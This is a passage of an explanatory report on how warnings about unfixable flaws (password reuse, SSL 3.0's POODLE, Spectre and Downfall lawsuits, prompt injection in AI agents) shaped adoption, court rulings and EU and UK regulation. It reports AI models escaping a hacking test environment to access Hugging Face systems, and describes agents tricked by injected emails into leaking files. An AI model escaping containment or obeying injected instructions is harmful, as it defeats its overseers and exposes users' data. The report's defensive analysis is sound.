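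To make the requirement work, GitHub also redesigned the enrolment process, let people use its mobile app as a second factor, and introduced passkeys. Twenty-eight days after enrolment, it asked people to check that their second factor still worked, and a quarter of users found and corrected a problem that might have locked them out. Support requests about second factors fell by a third. The 95% therefore resulted from both the requirement and careful design, and GitHub's users are also more technical than most. GitHub did not report whether fewer accounts were broken into.

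| What happened | Who had to act | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|
| Sites announced breaches | Each customer | 13% of affected participants changed the password within three months |
| A browser extension warned about leaked passwords | Each user | A password change after 26% of warnings |
| GitHub required a second factor | Each contributor, to comply with the requirement | Nearly 95% enrolled |
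| Google turned on two-step verification | Google | Over 150 million people enrolled |

Since May 2025, new Microsoft accounts have had no password by default, which leaves users no password to reuse. The default does not affect people who already had an account with a password. Microsoft's *Pushing passkeys forward* (2025) also reports that about 98% of attempts to sign in with a passkey succeed, compared with 32% for passwords. People who set up passkeys may be more comfortable with technology than those who don't, which may explain part of the gap. But if passkeys are even somewhat easier to use, a service has a commercial reason to adopt them whether or not anyone heeds warnings about passwords.

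### AI agents after December 2025

The timing of changes to AI agents makes it difficult to attribute them to the admission that prompt injection may be permanent. OpenAI shipped the retrained Atlas model in response to a new class of attacks found in its own testing, and it did this before publishing its statement of 22 December 2025. OpenAI was already recommending logged-out mode, and the agent already asked users for confirmation, before the statement explained these precautions.

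The best-known advice to keep AI browsers out of companies also came before OpenAI's statement. In early December 2025, the research firm Gartner told security chiefs to block AI browsers for now. It was worried about injected instructions, but also about browsers sending sensitive data to their makers' servers and employees having an agent complete their mandatory training. A company that followed this advice might have blocked AI browsers even if prompt injection had a fix.

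In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, a more restrictive setting for ChatGPT. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages. This blocks one route for stolen data, because even if the model follows an injected instruction, it cannot send data to an attacker's website through a live request. But Lockdown Mode is optional, and OpenAI intended it for a small number of people who face unusual risks, such as executives at prominent organisations. Most users still have the ordinary settings, and the experience with passwords suggests that few will change them.

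Governments have not started advising against agents since then. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), whose cyber security centre led the work on the six agencies' May guidance, repeated the milder version of its advice on low-risk tasks. It encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". It also recommended human approval for sensitive actions and a way to interrupt an agent mid-task.

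The directorate gave this advice in response to an incident at OpenAI. During a test of hacking ability, AI models broke out of their test environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The directorate pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards that normally restrict such activity. The incident would still have been a very good opportunity to advise against using agents at all, but the directorate recommended adopting them gradually.

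Many companies had already begun using or developing AI agents. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes guidance for these companies from AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and the SANS Institute (a security training organisation). The guidance is to apply access rules before data reaches the model. If an employee can't open a salary record in the company's ordinary software, an agent working for that employee should not be able to retrieve it either. The guidance summarises this principle as "The model is never the control," which is close to David C's advice to assume that an injection will succeed.

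The same guidance tells companies to monitor their highest-risk agents first and to collect at least 30 days of data before adjusting the rules that detect unusual behaviour. Pogorelec notes that those agents are running during this period. The advice makes sense only if companies have already given agents risky work, which the strict version of the May guidance told them not to do.

Adoption figures don't show whether the warnings slowed anyone down. Pogorelec cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that 80% of organisations have adopted AI but only 10% have governance for it. An office that uses a chatbot to draft letters could count towards the 80%, so the share of organisations that let agents act on their own may be much lower. Measuring a warning's effect would require data on how many companies used agents before and after it, and what permissions those agents had.

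Incident figures need similar care. IBM research in 2025 found that breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of unsupervised AI use. These organisations may also be careless in other ways, so the AI use did not necessarily cause the extra expense. The Hugging Face break-in would count as an incident involving AI agents but not as a prompt injection, because the models were pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them and nobody had planted instructions for them to find. A vendor counting attempted injections, a response team counting confirmed thefts and an insurer counting claims could report very different trends for the same year.

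### SSL 3.0: a flaw in something people could give up

A warning about an older flaw had much clearer results. SSL 3.0 was a protocol, or set of rules, for encrypting the connection between a browser and a website. Its successor, TLS, arrived in 1999, but browsers and websites kept accepting SSL 3.0 so that old equipment would still work. On 14 October 2014, researchers at Google disclosed POODLE, an attack on SSL 3.0.

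1. The attacker controls part of the victim's network, for example a public Wi-Fi connection, and gets the victim's browser to run code that sends many requests to a website.
2. The attacker interrupts attempts to connect with TLS until the browser and the website fall back to SSL 3.0.
3. The attacker alters an encrypted request. SSL 3.0 does not properly check the padding, which is filler that brings a message up to the required length, so about one alteration in 256 gets through. When it does, the attacker can work out one byte of the message.
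4. The attacker repeats this until it reveals a whole secret, such as the cookie that keeps the victim logged in.

Netcraft, an internet security company, estimated 256 requests for each byte. A 16-byte cookie would therefore take about 4,096 requests, which a browser can send without the user noticing.

The US government's alert, CISA's *SSL 3.0 Protocol Vulnerability and POODLE Attack*, came out three days after the disclosure. It states that there was "currently no fix" because the problem was "fundamental to the protocol", and in the same sentence recommends disabling SSL 3.0. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, also called the weakness unavoidable in SSL 3.0 and told customers that the fix was to move to a newer protocol. A website that stopped accepting SSL 3.0 no longer had the weakness, although the protocol itself could not be repaired.

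SSL 3.0 was easy to give up because hardly anyone still needed it. Mozilla (2014) reported that only about 0.3% of Firefox's encrypted connections used it. About 0.42% of the million most popular domains depended on it in some way. However, almost every website still accepted it, and an attacker could force a connection to fall back to it, so people who did not normally use SSL 3.0 were also at risk.

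| Date | What was measured | SSL 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Encrypted connections made by Firefox | About 0.3% used it |
| Just before the disclosure | Popular websites | 98% accepted it |
| November 2014 | Popular websites | 60.6% accepted it |
| Five months after the disclosure | Popular websites | About 50% accepted it |
| 2015 | Observed email and chat connections | 1.74% used it |
| 2023 | Online public services around the world | Under 2% accepted it |

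The PKI Consortium (2014), an industry group, cited a survey of the 200,000 most popular sites for the fall from 98% to about 61%. The survey was by SSL Pulse, a project run by the security researcher Ivan Ristić, who gave the exact November figure in his *Cryptography & Security Newsletter*. SecurityWeek used the project's data again five months after the disclosure. The last two rows of the table cover different groups of systems, so they don't continue the same trend. *TLS in the wild* (2015) found that almost no email or chat servers preferred SSL 3.0. The connections that still used it probably came from outdated software on users' machines. The 2023 figure is from *A worldwide overview on the information security posture of online public services* (2023).

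Support for SSL 3.0 fell by 37 percentage points in a month, which is hard to explain without POODLE. TLS had officially made the protocol obsolete 15 years earlier, but nearly every site still accepted it. Sites needed a replacement before they could drop SSL 3.0, but having one wasn't enough to make them do it. In October 2014, a practical attack, advice to disable the protocol, and deadlines from browser makers came within days of each other. The figures don't separate the effects of these events, or show whether the words "no fix" made any difference beyond the news of the attack.

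Ristić noted that content delivery networks, which carry traffic for large numbers of websites, led the move away from SSL 3.0. When Cloudflare disabled the protocol for all its customers, many sites changed at once without their administrators having to read an advisory. Cloudflare expected this to affect less than 1% of its traffic, and much of that small share came from attacks and web crawlers.

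### Why the browser makers mattered

Website administrators who disabled SSL 3.0 risked losing a few visitors with very old software, mostly Internet Explorer 6, while browser makers who disabled it risked losing users who could no longer reach outdated sites. Princeton CITP's *POODLE and the fundamental market failure of browser security* explains how the risk to browser makers had delayed the change for years. If a browser fails to open a bank's website, some users will switch to another browser and never return, but very few people will switch to a browser because it dropped an old protocol. Every browser maker might prefer to see SSL 3.0 gone, but each had a reason to let another go first. The article suggests that they should have agreed five or ten years earlier on a common date to disable it.

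Browser makers can coordinate like this because there are so few major browsers. Mozilla said it had made its plan with other browser makers, and set 25 November 2014 for Firefox to stop supporting SSL 3.0 by default, which gave websites six weeks to prepare. Chrome 39 stopped falling back to SSL 3.0 around the same time. Websites that still depended on the protocol then had to change or lose visitors, whatever their owners thought about the risk.

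The companies could also keep SSL 3.0 and reduce the danger with TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV, an addition to the protocol that stops an attacker from forcing a modern browser and website back to the older version. Both the browser and the website must support it, and it doesn't protect people whose software can use only SSL 3.0. Ristic (2014), in *SSL 3 is dead, killed by the POODLE attack*, noted that browser makers seemed uninterested in a workaround for the encryption itself. He predicted that they would be able to retire the protocol because few people used it and the attack was serious enough, although in his experience the industry usually struggled to abandon old protocols.

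The payment card industry also pushed companies to drop SSL 3.0. According to a comment on a forum run by the network company F5, the card security standard required existing systems to do so by 30 June 2016. Some of the later decline may be due to companies that wanted to keep accepting cards.

Operators were slower to drop the next versions, TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1. In the 2023 study of public services, about a third of the platforms still accepted each of them, although both were obsolete and better versions had been available for years. According to the study, operators may have kept them to support older devices, the same reason they had once given for keeping SSL 3.0.

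## What courts have made of unfixable flaws

US courts have given chip makers little reason to change their products. Judges have dismissed nearly every claim by buyers of processors with Spectre-class flaws, mostly because the chips still worked as processors. Companies have fared worse in cases over password reuse, because regulators expected them to plan for customers reusing passwords.

### Defects, warnings and safer designs

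A buyer who sues over a security flaw first has to show a loss, such as a slower machine or a lower resale value. The buyer can argue that the product was defective, or that the seller had a duty to disclose the flaw and didn't. If the seller warned buyers, the court may also have to decide whether the warning excuses a design that could have been safer.

A widely used US test for defective design comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that has force only where courts adopt it. A design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Someone injured by a saw might point to a blade guard that the maker left off. The maker could reply that the guard would have made the saw too expensive or useless. But if the maker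 could reasonably have fitted the guard, a warning label is not enough.

An older rule covers products that nobody can make safe. A comment in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) calls them "unavoidably unsafe" and gives the example of the rabies vaccine, which could have terrible side effects but protected people from a fatal disease. The seller is not strictly liable for harm if the product's benefits justify its risk, it was properly prepared, and it came with a proper warning. Courts have used this rule mainly for drugs, vaccines and medical devices.

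An unfixable flaw could fall under either rule, depending on why nobody can fix it. A chipmaker resembles the vaccine maker if every fast processor must use speculative execution, but it resembles the saw maker if a competitor sells an equally fast chip without the flaw.

Courts have rarely applied either rule to insecure software, partly because US courts decide case by case whether software is a "product". The EU's new product liability directive explicitly includes it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over a chatbot app after her son's suicide, to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. That early ruling concerned a death, but most security flaws cause only financial harm, for which the economic loss rule generally bars claims in negligence or strict liability. Buyers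 of flawed processors have therefore relied mostly on fraud and consumer protection law, so their cases have largely been about what the seller should have disclosed.

### Spectre and Meltdown buyers sue Intel

The courts combined lawsuits against Intel from across the country before Judge Michael Simon in Oregon. The buyers alleged two design defects. The first, which they said was unique to Intel, let a processor working on a guess fetch secrets that the program had no permission to read. The second, which other makers' chips also had, left traces of those secrets in the cache after the processor discarded the guess.

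Simon first dismissed the case, *In re Intel Corp. CPU Marketing, Sales Practices and Products Liability Litigation*, in March 2020 because the buyers had not shown that they had lost anything. They said they would have paid less if they had known about the flaws, but gave no facts about the market for computers with Intel chips. Simon compared them with Toyota owners who had sued because hackers could attack their cars. The owners lost, partly because nearly every car on the market had wireless features that might be vulnerable. Similarly, the second defect affected all the chips on the market, and the buyers had not explained how it could have changed the price of Intel's chips.

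Under this reasoning, the most widespread flaws are the hardest to sue over. If every comparable product has the same weakness, a well-informed buyer has no better option, and the price may not fall.

The buyers tried again with a 409-page complaint. In March 2021, Simon (2021) permanently dismissed their fraud claims, partly because Intel had not concealed the flaws. The buyers had cited technical papers and Intel's patent filings to prove that the company knew of the risk, but the same documents showed that the industry knew too. The buyers objected that ordinary shoppers do not read such papers. Simon answered that product reviewers and competitors can explain them to the public.

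That standard is generous to vendors, because a paper written for engineers can defeat a concealment claim by someone who bought a laptop in a shop. Simon did not decide whether technical papers would have been enough if Intel had known of actual data breaches.

His second reason was that Intel had no duty to disclose the flaws. In *Hodsdon v. Mars* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, read California law as requiring sellers to disclose a defect only if buyers would care about it, it is central to the product's function, and there is a further reason for a duty, such as the seller having exclusive knowledge of it. *Hodsdon* was about chocolate made with child labour. Many shoppers would want to know about the labour, but it does not affect whether the chocolate can be eaten.

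The Intel buyers argued that a processor's function is to process *securely*. Simon disagreed in the same 2021 order (also available as *Gilman v. Intel Corporation*), because the chips had continued to serve as the "brains" of their computers and nobody alleged that the flaws had led to a breach. He called the worst slowdown that the buyers reported after patching, 30%, "an infinitesimal change", though most people who had paid extra for a fast chip would disagree. His better argument was that a chip slowed by 30% performs like an older Intel chip, and the older chips plainly did their job.

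Simon contrasted the case with one about Symantec's Norton security software. Customers claimed that Norton had made their computers easier to attack, and another judge let their case proceed because protecting computers was the software's central function. By this reasoning, whether a seller has to disclose a weakness may depend on what the product is for.

### The part of the case that nearly survived

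In January 2022, Simon let seven plaintiffs continue with claims that Intel had acted unfairly. They had bought their devices after 1 September 2017, when Intel already knew about Spectre and Meltdown. They alleged that Intel had extended the embargo, the period in which companies keep a flaw secret while they prepare patches, so that it would last through the Christmas shopping season.

Intel asked Simon to reconsider. The buyers responded in writing that their claims did not depend on the length of the embargo, and that they objected to Intel selling chips at full price while it knew more than its customers did. At the hearing, their lawyer said they had meant to write that their claims were not "solely" about the delay, but Simon held them to their written version. Simon (2022) pointed out that such sales happen during every embargo, and he dismissed the entire case on 7 July.

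He therefore never decided whether a vendor may lawfully delay disclosing a flaw until after a profitable season. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, he also declined to set a standard length for embargoes, which might relieve technology companies. Industry groups had filed a brief opposing a fixed limit of 90 days. In *Ninth Circuit Avoids Vulnerability Disclosure Precedent Following Amicus Brief*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes this brief as integral to the dismissal and says the appeals court confirmed that the sequence of discovery and disclosure was not unfair. That overstates the result, since the buyers had given up the argument about delay before Simon ruled.

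### The Ninth Circuit's reasons

The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal on 2 November 2023. The three judges accepted that a processor's level of security "may well be material to consumers". But they agreed with Simon that the risk in this case did not make the defects central to what a processor does, so Intel had no duty to disclose them. Because it had no such duty, selling the chips without mentioning the flaws was not unfair conduct either.

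The judges also found that the buyers had not plausibly shown that the speed lost to the patches outweighed the benefit of "at least partial protection from security attacks". A mitigation can therefore count in a vendor's favour.

Intel's public statements hardly mattered in court. The buyers complained that Intel had told the press the problem was industry-wide, in wording that security experts argued over in January 2018. The judges replied that a reasonable consumer would not have been misled, because AMD had publicly denied this, and that none of the buyers claimed to have relied on the statement.

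The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, though they may find it persuasive. It also does not address the question of safer designs. The buyers alleged that AMD's chips avoided most of the attacks by returning dummy values during speculation where Intel's returned real ones. If that is true, the buyers had a plausible alternative design for the flaws unique to Intel. They had none for Spectre, which also affected AMD's chips.

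### AMD and the missing victim

AMD's customers said in their own lawsuit, *Hauck v. Advanced Micro Devices*, that their computers had slowed down after they installed Spectre patches. Judge Lucy Koh accepted this as a real loss, which met the first requirement for the case to proceed. But she had already rejected the idea that a slowdown of 5% to 30% made the processors unfit for ordinary use. She compared the processors to Toyota Priuses that used more fuel than their owners expected but could still be driven.

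The Ninth Circuit upheld her dismissal of the case in 2020, also in an unpublished decision. According to its later Intel ruling, the customers had not plausibly shown that the "theoretical risk" of a flaw nobody had yet exploited outweighed the other benefits of AMD's design. This is the closest these courts came to asking whether speculative execution is worth its risk. Their answer relied heavily on the absence of a known victim, but Spectre attacks leave no traces, so a customer whose secrets had leaked might never be able to prove it.

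### Downfall and the chips sold after 2018

The buyers in *Smith v. Intel* had a stronger argument, because they bought their chips after Intel had learned about Spectre and promised new hardware. They sued over Downfall, a related flaw disclosed in August 2023. It leaks data through AVX, instructions that speed up work such as encryption and video editing.

Bathaee Dunne's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), filed for five buyers, alleges that two researchers separately warned Intel about a weakness in AVX in the summer of 2018. It also alleges that Intel acknowledged both reports but sold chips with the weakness for years afterwards, and that the patch slowed some ordinary tasks by as much as 50%. No court has tested these allegations. When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and considers whether they would amount to a legal claim.

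Judge Haywood Gilliam of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first ruled on the case in August 2024. He accepted that it differed from the earlier ones, since Intel allegedly knew about the problem before these buyers paid. He also accepted that the flaw could have mattered to the buyers, who had cited research in which consumers valued an affected processor 85% lower. But he found, in what he called "a close call", that they had not connected the flaw to the processor's central function.

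Gilliam also refused to treat the patch that slowed the chip as a second defect, because the patch was not part of the chip when Intel sold it and the buyers had not plausibly shown that Intel would inevitably have to release one like it. Buyers suing over another unfixable flaw would have better evidence that a slowdown was inevitable if the vendor had said before the sale that it could contain such a flaw only by slowing the product down. No court has ruled on that argument.

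The negligence claim failed under the economic loss rule. The buyers argued that the rule didn't apply because the chip ran hotter and wore out the battery, damaging the rest of the computer, but Gilliam considered the chip and the computer a single product. The warranty claim failed partly because the two buyers who made it had bought their chips from retailers and had no direct contract with Intel.

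The buyers said in their revised complaint that a processor's central function is multitasking, which depends on keeping each program's data separate. Gilliam rejected this argument in *Smith v. Intel Corporation* (2025). He wrote that a defect can affect an important part of a product without making the product unusable. The buyers themselves had said in their complaint that the errors were "not apparent to users", and people were still using the affected chips.

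The buyers added a claim about a March 2018 editorial in which Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, wrote that redesigned chips would have "protective walls". They said this was false, but none of them said they had read the editorial.

| Claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel kept quiet about the flaw (California consumer law and fraud) | Dismissed, with permission to try again | Dismissed for good |
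| Intel made false statements (California consumer law) | Not yet part of the case | Dismissed for good |
| Intel should return money it unfairly kept (California law) | Dismissed, with permission to try again | Dismissed for good |
| Negligence and implied warranty (California law) | Dismissed, with permission to try again | No longer in the complaint |
| Similar claims under Oregon, Kansas, Illinois and Minnesota law | Not considered | Survived |

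The buyers gained little from the surviving claims. Gilliam kept them because Intel had argued against them too briefly, and he invited the company to challenge them again in more detail. He also doubted that California was still the right place to hear them. Courthouse News' *Intel ducks class action false advertising claims over slow CPUs* (2025) reports that the buyers had to choose between pursuing those claims and going straight to an appeal. There appears to be no later published ruling on the state claims.

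The requirement that a defect be central is also less settled than these defeats suggest. The buyers argued that the California Supreme Court had removed it in a 2024 case involving Uber. Gilliam did not think the ruling was clear enough, and said he would keep applying the requirement until California's courts or the Ninth Circuit addressed it more directly. If they drop it, future buyers could take their claims much further by showing that a flaw would have affected their decision to buy.

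### When customers reuse their passwords

23andMe tried to blame a breach on its customers. Between April and September 2023, an attacker used credential stuffing to open about 14,000 accounts at the genetic testing company. A feature for finding relatives brought the number of people whose information was exposed to about 6.9 million. That December, 23andMe's lawyers wrote to lawyers for some of the victims that users had "negligently recycled and failed to update their passwords", and argued that the breach was therefore not the result of poor security at the company.

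This argument has some force against the 14,000 people whose accounts the attacker opened, but very little against everyone else. For each of those accounts, nearly 500 other people lost data. Unique passwords of their own would not have protected them, because 23andMe had designed its service to share information between relatives.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, fined 23andMe £2.31 million in June 2025 over a data breach affecting 155,592 people in the UK. It found that the company had weak password rules, did not require a second factor to log in, and let anyone logged in to an account download its raw genetic data without further proof of identity. 23andMe had also missed signs of the attack. It looked into suspicious activity in July 2023, and in August it dismissed as a hoax a claim that someone had stolen data on more than 10 million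 users. It began a full investigation only in October, after an employee found the stolen data advertised on Reddit.

Under the regulator's decision, which was not a court judgment, 23andMe had a duty to protect people whose passwords had leaked elsewhere and to notice when somebody was using those passwords. In the United States, 23andMe agreed in 2024 to settle customers' claims for $30 million, before a court had ruled on its attempt to blame the customers.

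US authorities had already pursued other companies over credential stuffing. In 2017, the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against TaxSlayer, an online tax preparation service. Attackers had gained access to nearly 9,000 accounts in late 2015 and used some of them to claim other people's tax refunds. The Commission alleged that TaxSlayer had failed to assess the risk or use adequate login checks. The attack stopped when the company introduced a second login factor. TaxSlayer settled and agreed to have outsiders assess its security every two years for a decade.

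New York's attorney general sued the doughnut chain Dunkin' in 2019, largely over its response to attacks on customer accounts. Over five days in 2015, attackers broke into nearly 20,000 accounts, many of them linked to cards that held money. According to the attorney general, Dunkin' did not warn those customers, reset their passwords or freeze their cards. Dunkin' settled in 2020, paying $650,000 and agreeing to notify customers, reset passwords and refund money that thieves had spent.

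Both companies settled, so neither case produced a ruling that a business must protect customers who reuse passwords. But the authorities made similar demands in all three cases, and no company avoided them by blaming its customers' habits. The authorities had advantages over the people who sued Intel. They could rely on laws about how companies protect customers, so they did not have to prove that security was central to the product. They could also identify victims and name an affordable measure that would have stopped most of the attacks.

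### What an admission about prompt injection could prove

No court appears to have decided the legal effect of a vendor's admission that prompt injection may be permanent. In December 2025, OpenAI said the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved. If an injected email later made a customer's agent send confidential files to a stranger, both sides in a lawsuit would have to argue from older law.

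The vendor would present the statement as a warning, and could say that it hid nothing and that the customer chose to connect the agent to the files anyway. Simon's 2021 ruling would help, because he found that Intel had not concealed facts already known in the industry, and OpenAI's admission was far easier to understand than a paper on processor caches. The vendor might also compare the agent to the rabies vaccine, as a useful product that nobody yet knows how to make safe. That comparison would be weak, since no court is known to have extended the rule to AI agents, and an email assistant is rarely as necessary as a vaccine is after a bite from a rabid dog.

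The customer would present the same statement as proof that the vendor knew about the flaw. In California, a buyer who sues over an undisclosed defect must show that the seller knew of it at the time of sale. In a negligence case, the statement would also make it hard for the vendor to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

Proving that the vendor knew of the flaw would not be enough to win the case, as the Downfall buyers discovered. The customer would probably also have to show that a safer design was available. That design would not have to stop every injection, and could be an agent that starts with fewer permissions or one whose actions pass through a separate program such as CaMeL. The vendor's admission helps the customer here, because a vendor that believes its model will sometimes follow instructions from strangers has a strong reason to limit what the model can do. The vendor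 would answer that such limits remove much of what customers are paying for, and a court would have to weigh that loss against the added safety.

The customer would still face the obstacles that the processor buyers failed to overcome. The loss might be purely financial, and a business customer may have signed a contract that limits the vendor's liability. A judge could also decide that an agent fooled by one email still performs its central function, handling email. The customer could reply that following a stranger's instructions defeats the purpose of an assistant, much as weakening a computer's defences defeated the purpose of Norton. A documented theft would also make the harm much less theoretical than it was in the AMD case.

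The warning protects the vendor less if the victim is not its customer. A law firm may have read OpenAI's statement before giving an agent access to its email, but a client whose documents leaked probably had not. The client might find it easier to sue the law firm, which owed the client a duty of confidentiality and had public warnings from both OpenAI and the NCSC. An admission meant to protect the vendor could therefore increase its customers' legal risk, because they would have to explain why they gave the agent access to confidential files.

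A court would also look at how useful the warning was. Under ordinary product liability law, an adequate warning describes the danger and explains how to avoid it. OpenAI's statement did both, but it did not rule out any task. A customer who followed all the advice and still lost the files would have a much stronger case than one who ignored it.

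## How regulators write rules for flaws that remain

Regulators have five main ways to respond to a flaw that no patch can remove. They can ban the affected product or feature, require a substitute, require mitigation, require someone to disclose the risk, or make the maker pay for the harm. British, American and EU rules now include examples of all five, although several have yet to take effect.

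| Approach | Example | Who has to act | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid a feature | UK ban on universal default passwords | Companies that make or sell consumer devices | Since 29 April 2024 |
| Forbid a product and require a substitute | CISA's directive on unsupported network devices | US federal civilian agencies | Since February 2026, with deadlines up to February 2028 |
| Require mitigation | EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Makers of hardware and software | From 11 December 2027 |
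| Require mitigation | EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Require disclosure to authorities | EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Makers of hardware and software | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Ask for disclosure to customers | UK code and ETSI standard on AI security | Developers and operators of AI systems | Voluntary, since 2025 |
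| Make the maker pay | EU product liability directive | Makers of products, including software | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

### Two rules that remove the choice

Since April 2024, UK law has prohibited consumer devices that share a default password, such as "admin" on every unit. Each camera or router must have its own password or make the owner choose one, and makers can't number the passwords in sequence. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

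A manufacturer that sets the same default password on every unit is reusing a password, and anyone who knows it can log in to all of them. In 2016, the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of devices by trying about 60 common factory logins. The ban on universal defaults protects owners who would never read an instruction in the manual to change the password. It does not stop an owner from choosing a password they already use on another site.

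CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-02 covers edge devices, which are routers, firewalls and similar equipment that connect an organisation's network to the internet. Once a vendor stops supporting such a device, any new flaw in it is permanent in practice, because only the vendor could fix it and it has decided not to. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, agencies had three months to find the devices on CISA's list. They have a year to replace those already past the end of support, and 18 months to deal with the others they identify. GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* gives the last deadline as 24 months.

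Only the three-month deadline has passed, in May 2026, and CISA does not appear to have published figures on how many agencies met it. The directive does not bind other organisations, but the FBI has published a fact sheet, co-written by the NCSC, urging them to act against the same threat.

CISA's instruction resembles CERT/CC's advice to replace processors, which was withdrawn in 2018, but CISA's is much easier to follow. Agencies can buy supported firewalls, they have at least a year to do so, and CISA can require them to. Neither this rule nor the one on passwords would transfer easily to prompt injection. A manufacturer can print a different password on each label for almost nothing, but nobody sells a general-purpose language model known to be free of the flaw.

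### Known, exploitable and still on sale

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that connects to another device or a network. From 11 December 2027, products must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A maker that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Read literally, the rule would seem to ban any product in which a language model reads text from strangers. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, a definition broad enough to include prompt injection, which is very well known. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions", and the EchoLeak researchers showed that this was possible in a product on sale.

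The European Commission, the EU's executive body, reads the rule less strictly. Its staff write in *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) that a product need not be free of all vulnerabilities. Whether a vulnerability is exploitable depends on the individual product, including any "compensating controls" already in place. Their example is a smartphone whose password check an attacker can skip only by opening the phone and disturbing it with a laser. The maker may conclude that nobody could reasonably do this in practice.

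By the same reasoning, the same language model could be exploitable in one product but not in another. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can send anything to anyone has an exploitable vulnerability, but it arguably would not if it could only sort emails into folders, even though a stranger could still fool its model. This reading seems sensible because the best defences against prompt injection are in the system around the model.

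In July 2026 the Commission published longer guidance, which is not binding but will influence the authorities that enforce the Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that makers cannot eliminate all risk but must address the remaining risk well enough to meet the Act's requirements. If no available measure does that, they may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. This comes close to making a legal duty of David C's advice that some systems may not be a good use for language models.

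The Commission also says that neither cost, commercial strategy nor a maker's own tolerance for risk is enough by itself to show that the maker has dealt with a risk adequately. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the German security testing company SCHUTZWERK, adds that a maker cannot use a vague disclaimer to pass an unsolved design problem on to the customer. For example, telling customers to "operate in trusted networks only" does not replace a login on a control panel.

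An exception covers requirements that are incompatible with the nature of a product. A vendor might argue that separating instructions from data is incompatible with how a language model works. According to the FAQs, the vendor would still have to address the risk by other means, such as limiting the product to trusted environments or informing users. Limiting it to trusted environments could work for a model that answers questions using a company's own manuals, but not for one that reads email, because anyone can send an email.

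### No number for "appropriate"

The Act requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks" but does not say what attack success rate, if any, would be low enough. Technical standards may eventually give more detail. A product that follows a standard officially recognised for this purpose is presumed to comply. As of July 2026, no such standard existed for any kind of product, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

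For now, makers have to justify their own decisions. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes a playbook from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. For each vulnerability, a company decides whether to fix it, mitigate it, accept it for a defined period or defer it, then records its reasons, an owner and a review date. It tracks each accepted risk until a new release fixes it. Like CERT/CC's advice on mitigation, this procedure assumes that a fix will come. With prompt injection, the company would have to keep setting new review dates. The reviews might be useful if somebody checks each time whether the agent has gained new permissions, but they could also become a formality.

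After a product goes on sale, its maker must deal with new vulnerabilities throughout a support period, usually at least five years. The Commission's staff accept remedies other than a patch, such as a workaround or instructions for disabling a feature. They say a maker that cannot adequately address a very serious risk may have to withdraw or recall the product. They think this is most likely with hardware, but still exceptional.

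The rules also cover processors. A chip maker selling a design with a Spectre-class flaw in 2028 would probably rely on the available mitigations to show the remaining risk was acceptable. That argument depends partly on other companies having rebuilt their software, which the chip maker cannot check. A recall seems very unlikely, since most competing chips would have a similar weakness.

The launch rule also creates a more ordinary problem for hardware makers, who cannot always update a device remotely before it goes on sale. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade body, asked the Commission in *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) to accept good vulnerability handling as a mitigation in such cases. The Commission's staff have since said that if a flaw is discovered after a device enters the distribution chain, the maker need not fix it before the device reaches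 its buyer, but may have to provide an update once the buyer starts using the device. This does not help with flaws that were already known before the device left the factory.

### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

The Act's reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. Makers must report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or a mitigation is available, though Cyberresilienceact.eu mentions only a fix. Because mitigations count, the final report can still come due for a flaw that can't be fixed.

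The time limit for reporting starts when the maker is reasonably certain that someone has exploited the flaw in its own product. SCHUTZWERK notes that makers do not have to report a published attack that nobody appears to have used. The duty to report also covers products sold before the Act and continues after support ends.

A maker therefore does not have to file a report when it admits that a flaw is permanent, but it must when a criminal exploits the flaw. It is less clear how often a maker would have to report prompt injection. If all injections exploit a single vulnerability, one report might cover years of attacks. If each new route for stealing data is a separate vulnerability, the maker of a popular agent could have to file reports every week. The second reading would be more useful to the authorities, because each report would describe something the maker could block. It would also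 be consistent with how vendors have assigned CVEs.

ENISA's reporting platform does not yet record when a maker became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so the maker has to keep its own evidence that it met the deadline. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the platform will accept voluntary reports of other vulnerabilities and near misses in a later phase. Reports of injections that almost worked could be particularly useful, since they would show what attackers were trying before anyone lost data.

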